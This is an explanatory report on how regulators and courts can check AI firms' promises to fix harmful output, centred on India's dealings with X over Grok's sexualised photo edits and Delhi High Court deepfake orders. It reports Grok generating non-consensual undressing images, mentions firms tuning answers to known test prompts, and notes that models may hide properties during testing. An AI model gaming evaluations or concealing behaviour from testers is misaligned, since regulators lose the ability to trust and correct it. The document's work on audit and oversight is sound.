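# Checking AI companies' compliance promises when regulators and courts lack technical capacity

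## What it takes to check that an AI system has been fixed

AI systems sometimes produce unlawful or harmful material, such as sexual images of real people, and companies sometimes train them on data they had no right to use. When a regulator or court steps in, the company usually responds with a compliance promise, which is a statement that it has, for example, removed the images, stopped the chatbot from making them, deleted the data or put a review team to work. The promise usually comes from the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. The regulator or judge then has to decide how far to believe the promise, often without engineers and with no more access to the system than any user has.

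How hard it is to check a fix depends mostly on what the company promised. If the promise covers a list of web addresses, one person can check them in an afternoon. A promise about everything a system might do in the future is harder to check, because testing can show that the system's failure rate is below some limit but not that it is zero.

### Four kinds of promise

A takedown promise covers a list of items, such as forty posts. Anyone who has the list can open each address and see whether the item is still there. However, the company can block an item in one country but leave it up elsewhere, and copies can exist at addresses that aren't on the list. A hash (a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes) helps to find exact copies but misses cropped ones. Still, the check is finite, and after the last item the checker knows whether the company kept its promise about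 that list.

A prevention promise is a claim that the system can no longer produce such items. Testers have no list to work through when checking this claim. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the possible inputs are too numerous for testers to build a complete picture of a system from its inputs and outputs. A language model also picks each next word partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Safety training can make a harmful answer very improbable but rarely brings the probability to exactly zero, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's example, one model given one prompt produced no harmful answers at a low setting of randomness and four at a higher one. The best available evidence for a prevention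 promise is therefore a large sample of tests, together with an account of what the company changed.

To confirm that a company erased files as promised, an inspector needs to see its storage and backups. It is harder to confirm that a model trained on those files no longer carries their influence, which remains after the files are erased. The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without them. Because retraining is expensive, researchers have developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes the usual standard, which is that no observer should be able to tell the released model from one trained from scratch on the remaining data.

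The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides checks on unlearning into those that examine the model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Behaviour is the weaker evidence. According to *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, a company could in principle pass a comparison with a retrained model without deleting anything, unless something ties it to its original training procedure. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that outputs can suggest that a model has forgotten something while the computation behind the old knowledge stays intact, and that no existing check is both accurate and widely applicable. Examining the model's internals is not conclusive either, because ordinary updates also change them, so an auditor has to show that the change traces back to the deleted data. *TAPE*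 (2025) proposes comparing the model before and after unlearning, which works only if the company still has the old version and lets the auditor use it.

A company may also make a process promise, for example that it now has a moderation team, a complaints channel or a risk assessment. Confirming this requires documents, interviews and records of real cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods for proving that software meets a specification, concludes that such proofs can cover a precisely stated technical duty but cannot replace evidence about organisation and procedure. Even if a process exists exactly as described, it may not change the system's output.

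A single company letter may contain all four promises. A regulator who confirms the takedown has learned nothing about the other three.

### Where the safeguard sits

A prevention promise relies on at least one safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop harmful output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's safety account of its image generator, describes several. OpenAI filters the training data. A language model checks each request before it reaches the generator. A separate monitoring model examines the text and any uploaded pictures, then examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also suspends some accounts that repeatedly attempt biological misuse. A company can go further by removing a product feature or restricting it to paying users.

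What a fix covers depends on where the safeguard sits. A change to the model itself carries over to every product that runs that model, whereas a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning (further training by someone who holds the model) removes safeguards inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive. Ansari also stresses that a model's developer and deployer are often different companies, so the company making the promise may not control the layer that needs fixing.

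A company can apply different restrictions to different customers and products. OpenAI offers developers a "low" moderation setting for its image models that filters less strictly than the default, according to its documentation. In January 2026, xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying users on the social network X, while the standalone Grok app still made pictures for everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

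Chatbots can also behave differently in the app and through the API, the connection through which other software sends requests to a model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Safety behaviour can differ far more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller, and the app performed worse overall. A tester therefore cannot assume that either the app or the API is stricter, and has to test each product the promise covers.

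### Black-box and white-box access

In a black-box test, the tester sends prompts to a system and sees only its outputs. White-box access means access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), code or internal workings. Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, which gives limited internal information, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

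A large advantage of black-box testing is that it examines the product people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. But if a request fails, the tester can't tell whether the model has lost the ability or a filter blocked the request. The difference is important if the same model also runs somewhere without that filter. Casper and colleagues also warn that a company that knows the test prompts can adjust the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

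With white-box access, an auditor can run the model without its filters, use its internals to design stronger attacks, or fine-tune it to see whether a dormant ability returns. Nazeri and colleagues use internal signals to steer a model towards harmful answers, then use those answers to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability of harm, even when that probability is extremely small. White-box access is therefore very good for exposing a bad fix, but less good for certifying a sound one. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot rule out a property that a model hides during testing, and that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to fill that gap.

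### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a regulator sends a system *n* prohibited requests, each independent of the others, and the system refuses every one. Call the true failure rate on such requests *p*. The chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

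The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Drug-safety specialists use the same shortcut when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

If a system passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If users make 100,000 attempts of the kind tested each day, the system could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

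| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate still possible (95% upper bound) | Failures a day at 100,000 attempts, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10 |

People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in a million were harmful, that would be more than 3,000 harmful images a week. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million tests, none of which produced a harmful image.

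The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point about the same formula in tests of AI-text detectors. The tester also has to set the number of tests beforehand, because stopping when the results look good requires different mathematics.

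A reported failure rate of zero means little unless the number of tests is also known. OpenAI's system card reports a 0.00% rate of extremist images getting past every safeguard. The previous model's rate in the same category was 2.56%, which matches one failure in 39 prompts, and the category's other percentages also fit a set of 39. If the set had 39 prompts, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 7.4% on prompts of that kind.

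The formula also rests on two assumptions that real tests often violate. One is that the tests are independent. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary them, and a system that refuses one variant will probably refuse others from the same template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation between them, a set of prompts carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests. By that rough correction, 300 clean tests are equivalent to fewer than 90 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 3%.

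The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Without it, as Kaur shows, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. The users who matter most are the least like a random sample because they are looking for failures. They reword a refused request, try another language, or just send it again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many requests a model nearly always refuses still succeed occasionally. If a request works once in a thousand tries, someone who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper's method measures how close each test request comes to succeeding and extrapolates from those that come closest. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Most of those experiments relied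 on the model's internal word probabilities, which a tester with only black-box access may not get.

A failed test is much simpler to interpret than a passed one. If a company states that its system cannot produce a certain kind of image, and a tester produces one and can do it again, the statement is false. The tester has to record the prompt, the image and the date, and rule out a labelling mistake, but needs no statistics. If the company says only that its system rarely produces such images, one failure proves little. Kaur calculates that, for telling whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 tests is 1.4 times as informative as a run with one failure. A company thus has good reason to write that it has "strengthened its safeguards", and a regulator who accepts that wording gives up the promise that is easiest to disprove.

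### The parts of technical capacity

"Lack of technical capacity" can mean a shortage of staff, tools, access, legal power or time, which need different remedies. A data protection authority without engineers cannot design a test or judge one that a company hands over. A shortage of tools is probably the easiest to fix. Wang and colleagues had to build software that sends prompts through chat apps, and have released it for anyone to use.

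Getting enough access is harder. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that each expects outside evaluators to verify more than their access allows. Legal power can force a company to grant access, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a power to demand information helps only a regulator who already knows what to ask for and whom to ask. Without an independent way to check, the regulator has to rely on the company's description.

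The time needed for testing tends to get too little attention. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the providers' limits and avoid triggering their bot detection. At that pace, 300 tests take six hours and 2,995 take two and a half days. Companies also keep updating their models, so the results may apply to a version that users no longer have.

### Who has to prove it

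Whoever bears the burden of proof must provide the evidence, and loses if it falls short. If the regulator bears it, the company is presumed to have kept its promise until somebody finds a failure. A regulator with no means of testing will not find one, so a company's record looks better when its regulator is weaker.

If the burden of proof lies with the company, the work falls to the party that already has the engineers, the logs and the model. The regulator still needs enough skill to ask how many tests produced a report of zero failures and which product they covered, but reviewing evidence takes fewer people than producing it. Medicine adopted this approach. Kaur recalls that in early drug approvals the absence of side effects in small trials was treated as a sign of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials large enough to support the claim.

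Even with the burden shifted to it, a company cannot prove by testing that its system will never fail, so a regulator has to name a failure rate and a level of confidence that it will accept. Kaur suggests choosing them by weighing the harm of wrongly accepting a fix against the harm of a needless delay. A regulator who starts out undecided and considers the first mistake a hundred times worse should ask for 915 tests without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. To distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%, the regulator should ask for 92,097. An outsider limited to 150 queries every three hours through a chat app would need about eleven weeks of nonstop testing to run that many, while the company can test its own system directly.

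## India's IT ministry and X's assurances about Grok

In January 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) left it to the social network X to show that it had acted on the misuse of Grok, the chatbot on its platform, which users were asking to undress women in photographs. The ministry gave X 72 hours to explain in writing what it had done, and found the first answer inadequate. X then supplied two figures and an assurance of better safeguards. There is no public sign that the ministry tested whether the safeguards worked.

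### A button for editing photographs

X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, belong to the same group. In late December 2025 a new button let users alter images with Grok, and The Wire (2026) reported dozens of documented cases in which users had it remove clothing from pictures of real people. When one user questioned Grok about its output, the chatbot wrote that it regretted generating a sexualised image on 28 December of two girls it estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. This was not an admission by the company, because chatbots often produce apologies when a conversation leads there, and nobody at X or xAI had to take responsibility for the text.

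The ministry summoned senior members of X's India team to its New Delhi offices on 31 December, where they demonstrated how the image-editing prompts worked, according to Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026), which drew on reporting by the newspaper Mint. The officials were unconvinced and told X to comply with Indian law, and the India team passed the matter to X's global compliance division. The public record shows no other hands-on look at Grok by the ministry. X's staff ran this one, before X had promised to fix anything.

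Two days later Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of the upper house of Parliament who sits on its IT committee, wrote to the minister. According to Inc42's *MeitY Issues Notice To X Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok*, she complained that women who posted their own photographs had become targets because Grok altered the pictures on request instead of blocking such requests. The ministry sent X a formal notice within hours.

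### What the ministry demanded

The notice was based on X's safe harbour, its legal immunity for what users post. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 grants this immunity to "intermediaries", services that carry or host other people's material, as long as they meet certain duties. The IT Rules of 2021 set out these duties, which are heavier for very large platforms such as X. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), the ministry cited the duties to make efforts against unlawful content, to remove it quickly, and to take down sexual images of a person within 24 hours of a complaint. It also listed criminal laws that X and its officers might have broken.

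For the written report itself, the ministry relied on Rule 4(9), which obliges a large platform to supply clarifications and action taken reports on request. The full letter, reprinted in *'Grave violation of dignity'*, required X's report to cover:

- the technical and organisational measures that X had "adopted or proposed" for Grok
- the role of X's chief compliance officer in overseeing them
- action against offending content, users and accounts
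- arrangements for reporting certain crimes to the authorities, as Indian criminal procedure requires

The ministry addressed the letter to X's chief compliance officer for India, whom the Rules make responsible and liable for the company's compliance. This liability gives one person a reason to care whether the report is accurate, though it may also encourage careful wording. An officer in the India office also doesn't necessarily control how xAI's engineers build Grok.

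X also had to review how Grok processes prompts, handles images and applies its guardrails, so that it would not generate nudity or sexualised content "in any form whatsoever". X had to enforce its terms of service and remove the unlawful images already in circulation, while preserving the evidence. The ministry also asked for "ongoing, demonstrable and auditable compliance".

The ministry's demand that Grok never produce such images was strict, and a breach would have been easy to prove. But the ministry did not say what evidence X had to hand over. In its letter, it did not set a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate, name an auditor, or ask for access to the model. X could even have answered part of the request with plans, because it was allowed to list measures it had only "proposed".

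The letter threatened X with the loss of safe harbour. However, government sources quoted in ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026) said that a platform loses this immunity when someone brings a case in court and the platform is found to have neglected its duties. On that account, the ministry cannot remove the immunity itself. Someone has to sue or prosecute X, and a judge has to decide whether its precautions were good enough.

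The same sources said the immunity belongs to intermediaries like X, not to Grok. Whether a chatbot can qualify is still unsettled. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). X had reason to present the images as its users' work, since safe harbour covers what users post. X said publicly that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

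### Two answers from X

X asked for two more days and replied on 7 January. ThePrint's sources said the long reply affirmed X's respect for Indian law and set out its takedown policies, including those on non-consensual sexual images. They considered it inadequate, though neither "an eyewash nor defiant", and said it "missed" the details of what X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat.

The ministry then sent a second notice. X had promised to act against users who prompted Grok for such images and said it had blocked the content the government had flagged. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that officials objected that X had not explained which changes to Grok would stop it from making the images. Fewer people could misuse Grok's image tools on X now that they were limited to paying users, but the limit was not evidence that the tools would refuse such requests.

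X's second answer became public on 11 January. Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) cited unnamed government officials describing what X had told them. They said X had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. They also said it had "accepted its mistake", would not allow obscene imagery on its platform in future, and had put stronger measures in place to prevent people from generating and spreading it. The article did not identify these measures.

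### What the ministry checked

Ministry officials checked whether X's first reply was complete. They noticed what was missing and asked again, and X then provided the figures. This check didn't require engineers, but before accepting a complete report, officials need some way of finding out whether it is true.

The ministry could have checked part of the takedown fairly easily by opening the addresses of the content it had flagged itself. To check the rest of the 3,500 items, it would have needed a list from X, and the public record does not show whether X supplied one. It is also unclear whether X deleted the items everywhere or only hid them from users in India, because the officials' account used both "blocked" and "taken down". Someone checking from India would see the same result either way. Without an estimate of how many such images Grok had made, the 3,500 items X acted on could be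 nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Similarly, an official with the names of the 600 deleted accounts could confirm that the profiles were gone, but not that their owners had stayed off X.

The assurance about safeguards mattered most for future victims. The ministry could have tested it with a paid X account and photographs of a consenting colleague, but would also have had to decide which products to test. X's assurance, as officials relayed it, concerned "its platform", so it may not have covered the standalone Grok app, although the letter's subject line included xAI's other services.

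There is no public record of such a test, or of a fine, a prosecution or a court finding that X had lost its immunity in India over Grok. Officials may have tested the chatbot privately or negotiated further, but they have not disclosed any results. Neither X nor the ministry appears to have published the action taken report, so outsiders cannot compare it with what Grok did afterwards. Four days after the assurance became public, Gusain (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire for fake explicit images* that Grok could still generate and edit images much as before, despite further restrictions from xAI.

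Politics may explain the silence better than a shortage of technical skill does. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, points to this explanation. The ministry had often threatened platforms with the loss of safe harbour, and in one earlier dispute the authorities had sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices. It was noticeably milder towards X, at a time when the Trump administration opposed regulation of American technology companies. A ministry that wants to avoid a confrontation has little reason to check whether X kept its assurances. The public evidence does not show whether politics or a lack of capacity explains the silence, and both may play a part.

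### The rules of February 2026

A month after X's assurance, the ministry added duties about AI-generated media to the IT Rules. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) appeared in the official gazette on 10 February and took effect on 20 February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a gazette notice of 26 February, corrects some references to criminal statutes and confirms the date and number of the original. In August 2026, Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, and The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) both called the rules' new deadlines a proposal, although they had already been in force for more than five months.

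The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered and that people are likely to take for a real person or event. It does not cover a chatbot's written answers, or a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The ministry also excluded the ordinary preparation of documents and teaching materials, changes that only improve accessibility or clarity, and good-faith editing such as colour correction.

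A service that lets people make synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them from making unlawful material. The amendment lists sexual images of children, nonconsensual intimate images, false documents, material that helps someone obtain explosives or weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Lawful synthetic media must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. As far as technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent embedded information (metadata) with a unique identifier that traces the file to the service that made it. The service may not let anyone remove the label or metadata.

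Large social media platforms must also, before a post appears, ask the user to declare whether the material is synthetic, use technical means to verify the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check indicates that it is. If a platform knowingly permits synthetic material that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, the law treats the platform as having failed the due diligence required for safe harbour.

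The ministry also shortened the deadlines. A platform now has three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after a court order or a written, reasoned order from an authorised official. After a complaint about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including a doctored image, it has two hours instead of 24. It must answer ordinary complaints within seven days instead of 15.

An official with an ordinary account could observe some of this, as the table sets out.

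| Duty | What an official can see from outside | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Label synthetic media | Whether an image made with the platform's own tool carries a label | Unlabelled images that nobody recognises as synthetic |
| Embed metadata and an identifier | Whether a downloaded file contains them | Whether the company could feasibly have done more |
| Prevent removal of labels and metadata | Whether the platform's editing and reposting features strip them | What happens to copies on other services |
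| Ask users for a declaration | Whether the upload page asks | How many users answer truthfully |
| Verify the declaration | Whether a synthetic file uploaded as "real" gets a label | How often the check fails on everyday uploads |
| Stop unlawful generation | Whether the tool refuses the requests the official tries | The failure rate on other requests, and the measures behind a refusal |
| Remove within three hours of an order | Whether the item is still at its address when the time is up | Copies elsewhere, and whether users abroad can still see it |
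| Remove within two hours of a complaint | What the complainant passes on | Complaints that never reach an official |

The duty to verify users' declarations is the most promising one to test from outside. An official can upload synthetic files from test accounts, falsely declare that they are not synthetic, and count how many appear without a label. Uploading real photographs too would show how often the platform wrongly labels them. Both tests require a varied set of files but no access to the platform's code.

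However, a missed file does not by itself prove a breach. The gazette text limits the platform's responsibility to "reasonable and proportionate" measures for verification, and the duty to stop unlawful generation has a similar limit. In its January letter, the ministry had told X to ensure that Grok produced no such content at all. Under the new standard, a tester could show that a safeguard failed by obtaining one unlawful image. To prove that X broke the rule, the ministry would also have to know what X's measures were and show that they were unreasonable. The amendment does not require companies to publish test results, admit third-party auditors or give officials access to a model. The ministry can still demand an action taken report, but the report would be as hard to check as before.

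The label duty also became harder to measure between the draft and the final text. Singh notes that the draft required a label to fill 10% of the visible area, while the final version requires only that it be prominent. The change accommodates different formats and designs, but officials now have to argue about what "prominent" means, when they could have simply measured the label under the draft.

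The three-hour deadline is much easier to check. The state knows when it sent the order and can look at the web address three hours later. It already sends removal notices through a central website called Sahyog, so it could in principle record every platform's response times. The two-hour deadline runs from when a victim complains to the platform, and officials depend on the victim to tell them if nothing happens. The amendment therefore did most to help the state remove items it already knows about, and the state has much less control over what an image generator will produce next.

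### Detection tools without published accuracy

Officials need detection tools to find unlabelled synthetic media. In August 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, named three detection projects in a statement to Parliament, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI-generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Saakshya, from the public engineering institutes IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, uses several AI agents together to detect deepfakes. AI Vishleshak is meant to improve the detection of forged audio and video. A third institute, IIT Kharagpur, is working on a system to detect fake voices in real time.

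IANS's report gives no accuracy figure for any of them, so it is hard to know how useful they would be. The rate of false alarms matters especially. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are synthetic, it will flag 95 of them and 495 real ones, so fewer than one flag in six will be correct. Such a tool could help an investigator decide where to look, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that a platform had failed to label something.

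The ministry needed to know whether Grok would make more of the synthetic images, and it could find out by sending requests to Grok. Even a perfect detector would not have answered that question, because it would only have confirmed that the existing images were synthetic, which everyone already knew.

The government has budgeted little for AI safety work. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) sets out the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" branch, which includes the development of Indian tools and frameworks, receives 204.6 million of about 103.7 billion rupees, or 0.2%. The largest share, 44%, pays for computing capacity.

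### Fast removal and lawful speech

Critics of the February rules expect platforms to remove too much. *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026), published the day the rules took effect, reported that technology companies, lawyers and digital rights activists considered the three-hour deadline impossibly tight and a possible threat to constitutional freedoms. Singh argues that three hours leave little time for a person to review a post, so platforms will rely more on automated systems, which may mistake parody, satire or political comment for an unlawful deepfake. Singh adds that users will have almost no chance to contest an order before the post is removed, and that smaller platforms will struggle to pay for the staff and software they need to comply.

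The government defends the rules as necessary for citizens' safety. Officials told Singh's newspaper, *The Pioneer*, that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. This is a strong argument when a woman's doctored photograph is spreading, since most of the damage may be done on the first day. The amendment also provides some protection against careless orders by requiring that all orders be in writing and that police orders come from an officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher.

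The critics' prediction is plausible because a platform that leaves up an unlawful post risks its safe harbour, while the amendment expressly states that removing material under the rules does not endanger that immunity. An anxious compliance team will therefore remove a post when in doubt. In these accounts, neither side gives figures on how many lawful posts platforms have removed because of the deadline. The ministry is badly placed to collect them because it can see that a post is gone, but someone would have to review the post itself to judge whether it should have stayed up.

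The user who wrote a post is the person most likely to dispute its takedown. On 2 December 2026 the ministry advised platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notice, including the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). If platforms follow this advice, users will at least know what to dispute. The advice does not cover the separate blocking orders that the government issues under Section 69A of the IT Act.

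Such an advisory does not yet have the force of a rule. The ministry has proposed requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines, codes of practice and similar documents or face legal action. In August 2026 an official said the ministry might bring this proposal into force separately from other pending changes, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). There was no public sign by early December that it had done so.

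The proposal could greatly help the ministry check AI companies' promises. In binding advisories, it could specify what it left out of the January letter, such as how many tests a company must run, on which products, and what records it must hand over, without amending the Rules each time the technology changed. But the power would also extend well beyond image generators. In October 2026 the ministry used an advisory to urge platforms to act quickly on misleading content during a wave of protests, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Under the proposed rule, a platform that judged such posts to be lawful political speech could face legal action for ignoring the ministry's advice.

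## Indian courts' orders to remove deepfakes

In India, people who appear in deepfakes can also sue. High Court judges have ordered platforms to take down AI-made videos of journalists, actors and a spiritual leader, usually by listing the links to remove. A judge can check such a list without an engineer's help. But the list covers only the copies people have found, and the software that made the videos remains in use.

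### The Sadhguru order

Jagadish Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, is a spiritual leader with millions of followers. He and his Isha Foundation sued over fakes of his face and voice, relying on personality rights, which let well-known people control how others exploit their name, likeness and voice. On 30 May 2025, in *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr vs Igor Isakov & Ors*, Justice Saurabh Banerjee of the Delhi High Court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the suit continues.

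The claimants said they first noticed the fakes in December 2024, and they described what each of 41 defendants had done. One ran two websites that carried false news of Sadhguru's detention and a fake television interview, and that sent readers to a supposed trading platform. Another used his image and voice on Instagram to sell a hair product. Thirty-seven others posted YouTube videos that imitated his talks with an AI-generated voice. The claimants had also complained to YouTube on 10 and 13 May 2025.

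The judge let the claimants file recordings of the videos on an encrypted drive, together with a hash that the court registry keeps separately. If anyone later disputes the evidence, the court can use the hash to check whether the recordings have changed since they were filed. The hash can't show whether a video is fake or still online.

The claimants also sued "Ashok Kumar", a placeholder name for people they had not yet identified. They included the platforms and two government departments in the suit to get their help in carrying out the order. The platforms had to take down the listed links and give the claimants subscriber details for the accounts behind them.

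Justice Banerjee called this a "dynamic+" injunction, which Indian judges had already used against film piracy. It also covers sites that the claimants report later, because blocked websites, which he called "hydra-headed", reappear at new addresses. If the claimants found more deepfakes during the suit, they could ask Google, which owns YouTube, to remove them within 36 hours, according to SCC Online's *Delhi HC grants interim protection to Sadhguru's personality rights* (2025). The claimants had to find each copy themselves but could request its removal without going back to the judge.

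### What the platforms told the court

The case came back before a judge four and a half months later, on 14 October 2025. The Delhi High Court's order of that day, *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. versus Igor Isakov & Ors* (2025), records how Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora learned what the platforms and departments had done.

| Who reported | What their lawyer said | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
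| One platform | It had removed its listed link, though it considered the post satire | Recorded compliance and excused it from disclosing who had posted it |
| A second platform | It had removed its listed links | Recorded compliance |
| The two government departments | They had complied and would file an affidavit within a week | Recorded compliance the same day |
| Google | It had removed the listed links and acted on others reported later | Told it to meet the claimants about further copies |

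An affidavit is a written statement on oath, and anyone who lies in one risks prosecution. At this hearing, the judge accepted the lawyers' word and recorded that the departments had complied before they had filed their affidavit. The order does not mention anyone opening a link. The real check was the claimants' own search, because they were in court and had every reason to object if a listed video was still up.

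That search also found material that was not on the list. The claimants' lawyer pointed to a YouTube link that he called a gross misrepresentation. India TV (2025), a broadcaster that has filed its own deepfake suit, reported a surge in fraudulent YouTube advertisements since the May order, including false claims that Sadhguru had been arrested. Google could therefore truthfully say that it had removed every link on the list while viewers still saw the same fraud.

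Justice Arora told Google to use its own technology to try to remove identical or similar content, so that the claimants would not have to keep looking for it. She set no target for how much Google had to catch. She invited an affidavit on this point only to explain any technical limits, so if Google saw no such limits, it did not have to report any results. An instruction to try is also hard to enforce, since a surviving copy doesn't prove that Google made no effort.

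### Copies outside the list

A platform can remove one copy of a video and leave an identical one online. In *Ankur Warikoo & Anr. versus John Doe & Ors* (2025), Ankur Warikoo, who teaches personal finance online, told the Delhi High Court that he had reported three Instagram links to the same deepfake, in which he appeared to recommend a WhatsApp group for stock tips. Instagram's owner, Meta, had removed two of them, but the third was still up when Justice Amit Bansal ruled on 26 May. One of the removed copies had stayed online for more than five months and gained almost 66,000 views.

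Warikoo's lawyers gave Justice Bansal a table of 11 links, each with its publication date and the word "Active". He gave Meta 36 hours to remove them, and the same time for any deepfakes Warikoo reported later. Anyone with the table could have checked in a few minutes whether the links were down. The judge demanded an affidavit from Meta on the identities of the people behind the accounts, but not on whether the links had been removed.

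When the deadline starts with the victim's report, a platform can also meet it every time while a deepfake stays online permanently. If the platform always takes the full 36 hours, a fraudster can keep a copy online by posting a new one every 36 hours, even if the victim reports each one immediately.

The final judgment in a suit by the journalist Rajat Sharma allows even more time. On 24 August 2026, Justice Jyoti Singh gave Meta and Google 24 hours to acknowledge a new report and another 36 to act on it, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*. The IT Rules already gave platforms only two hours to deal with complaints about impersonation.

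Automatic matching can reduce the victim's work, but it suits film piracy better than deepfakes because a platform can compare a pirated film with the original, while a fraudster can use AI to generate a different video for every upload. A court could still test a platform's matching without hiring engineers by letting the claimant re-upload a banned video from a test account, along with cropped and re-recorded versions, and counting how many the platform catches.

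### Deciding whether a video is fake

Judges have largely avoided needing detection tools by relying on the claimant's word. On 7 November 2025, in *Rajat Sharma & Anr vs Tamara Doc & Ors*, Justice Arora gave Google 36 hours to take down two YouTube channels, noting that Sharma had stated on oath that the videos were doctored. Google had already closed two other channels after Sharma complained. Bar & Bench reported that Arora asked at the hearing, "where is the question of investigation?" once a person says that a video of them is a deepfake.

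This is a sensible shortcut, since people usually know whether they made a recording. But a public figure could also deny making a genuine one, and the uploader is seldom in court to object. For example, the defendants in Sharma's final judgment never filed a defence.

Two petitions in the Delhi High Court ask for general rules. The lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla filed one in 2023 and Sharma filed the other in 2024, and the judges have heard them together (*Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India*). Sharma's own injunction does not cover the apps and software that make deepfakes, but his petition asks the court to order that public access to them be blocked (The Week, *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report*, 2025).

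The petitions also led the government to describe its ability to detect deepfakes. In November 2024 the IT ministry reported that it was funding research, including a project to recognise fake speech with deep learning (Sourav, 2024, *Delhi High Court directs formation of committee to address deepfake concerns*). The ministry had also just formed a committee, and the judges gave the committee three months to make recommendations on the "creation, detection and removal" of deepfakes (Verdictum, *Centre To Form Committee To Frame Regulations On Deepfakes*).

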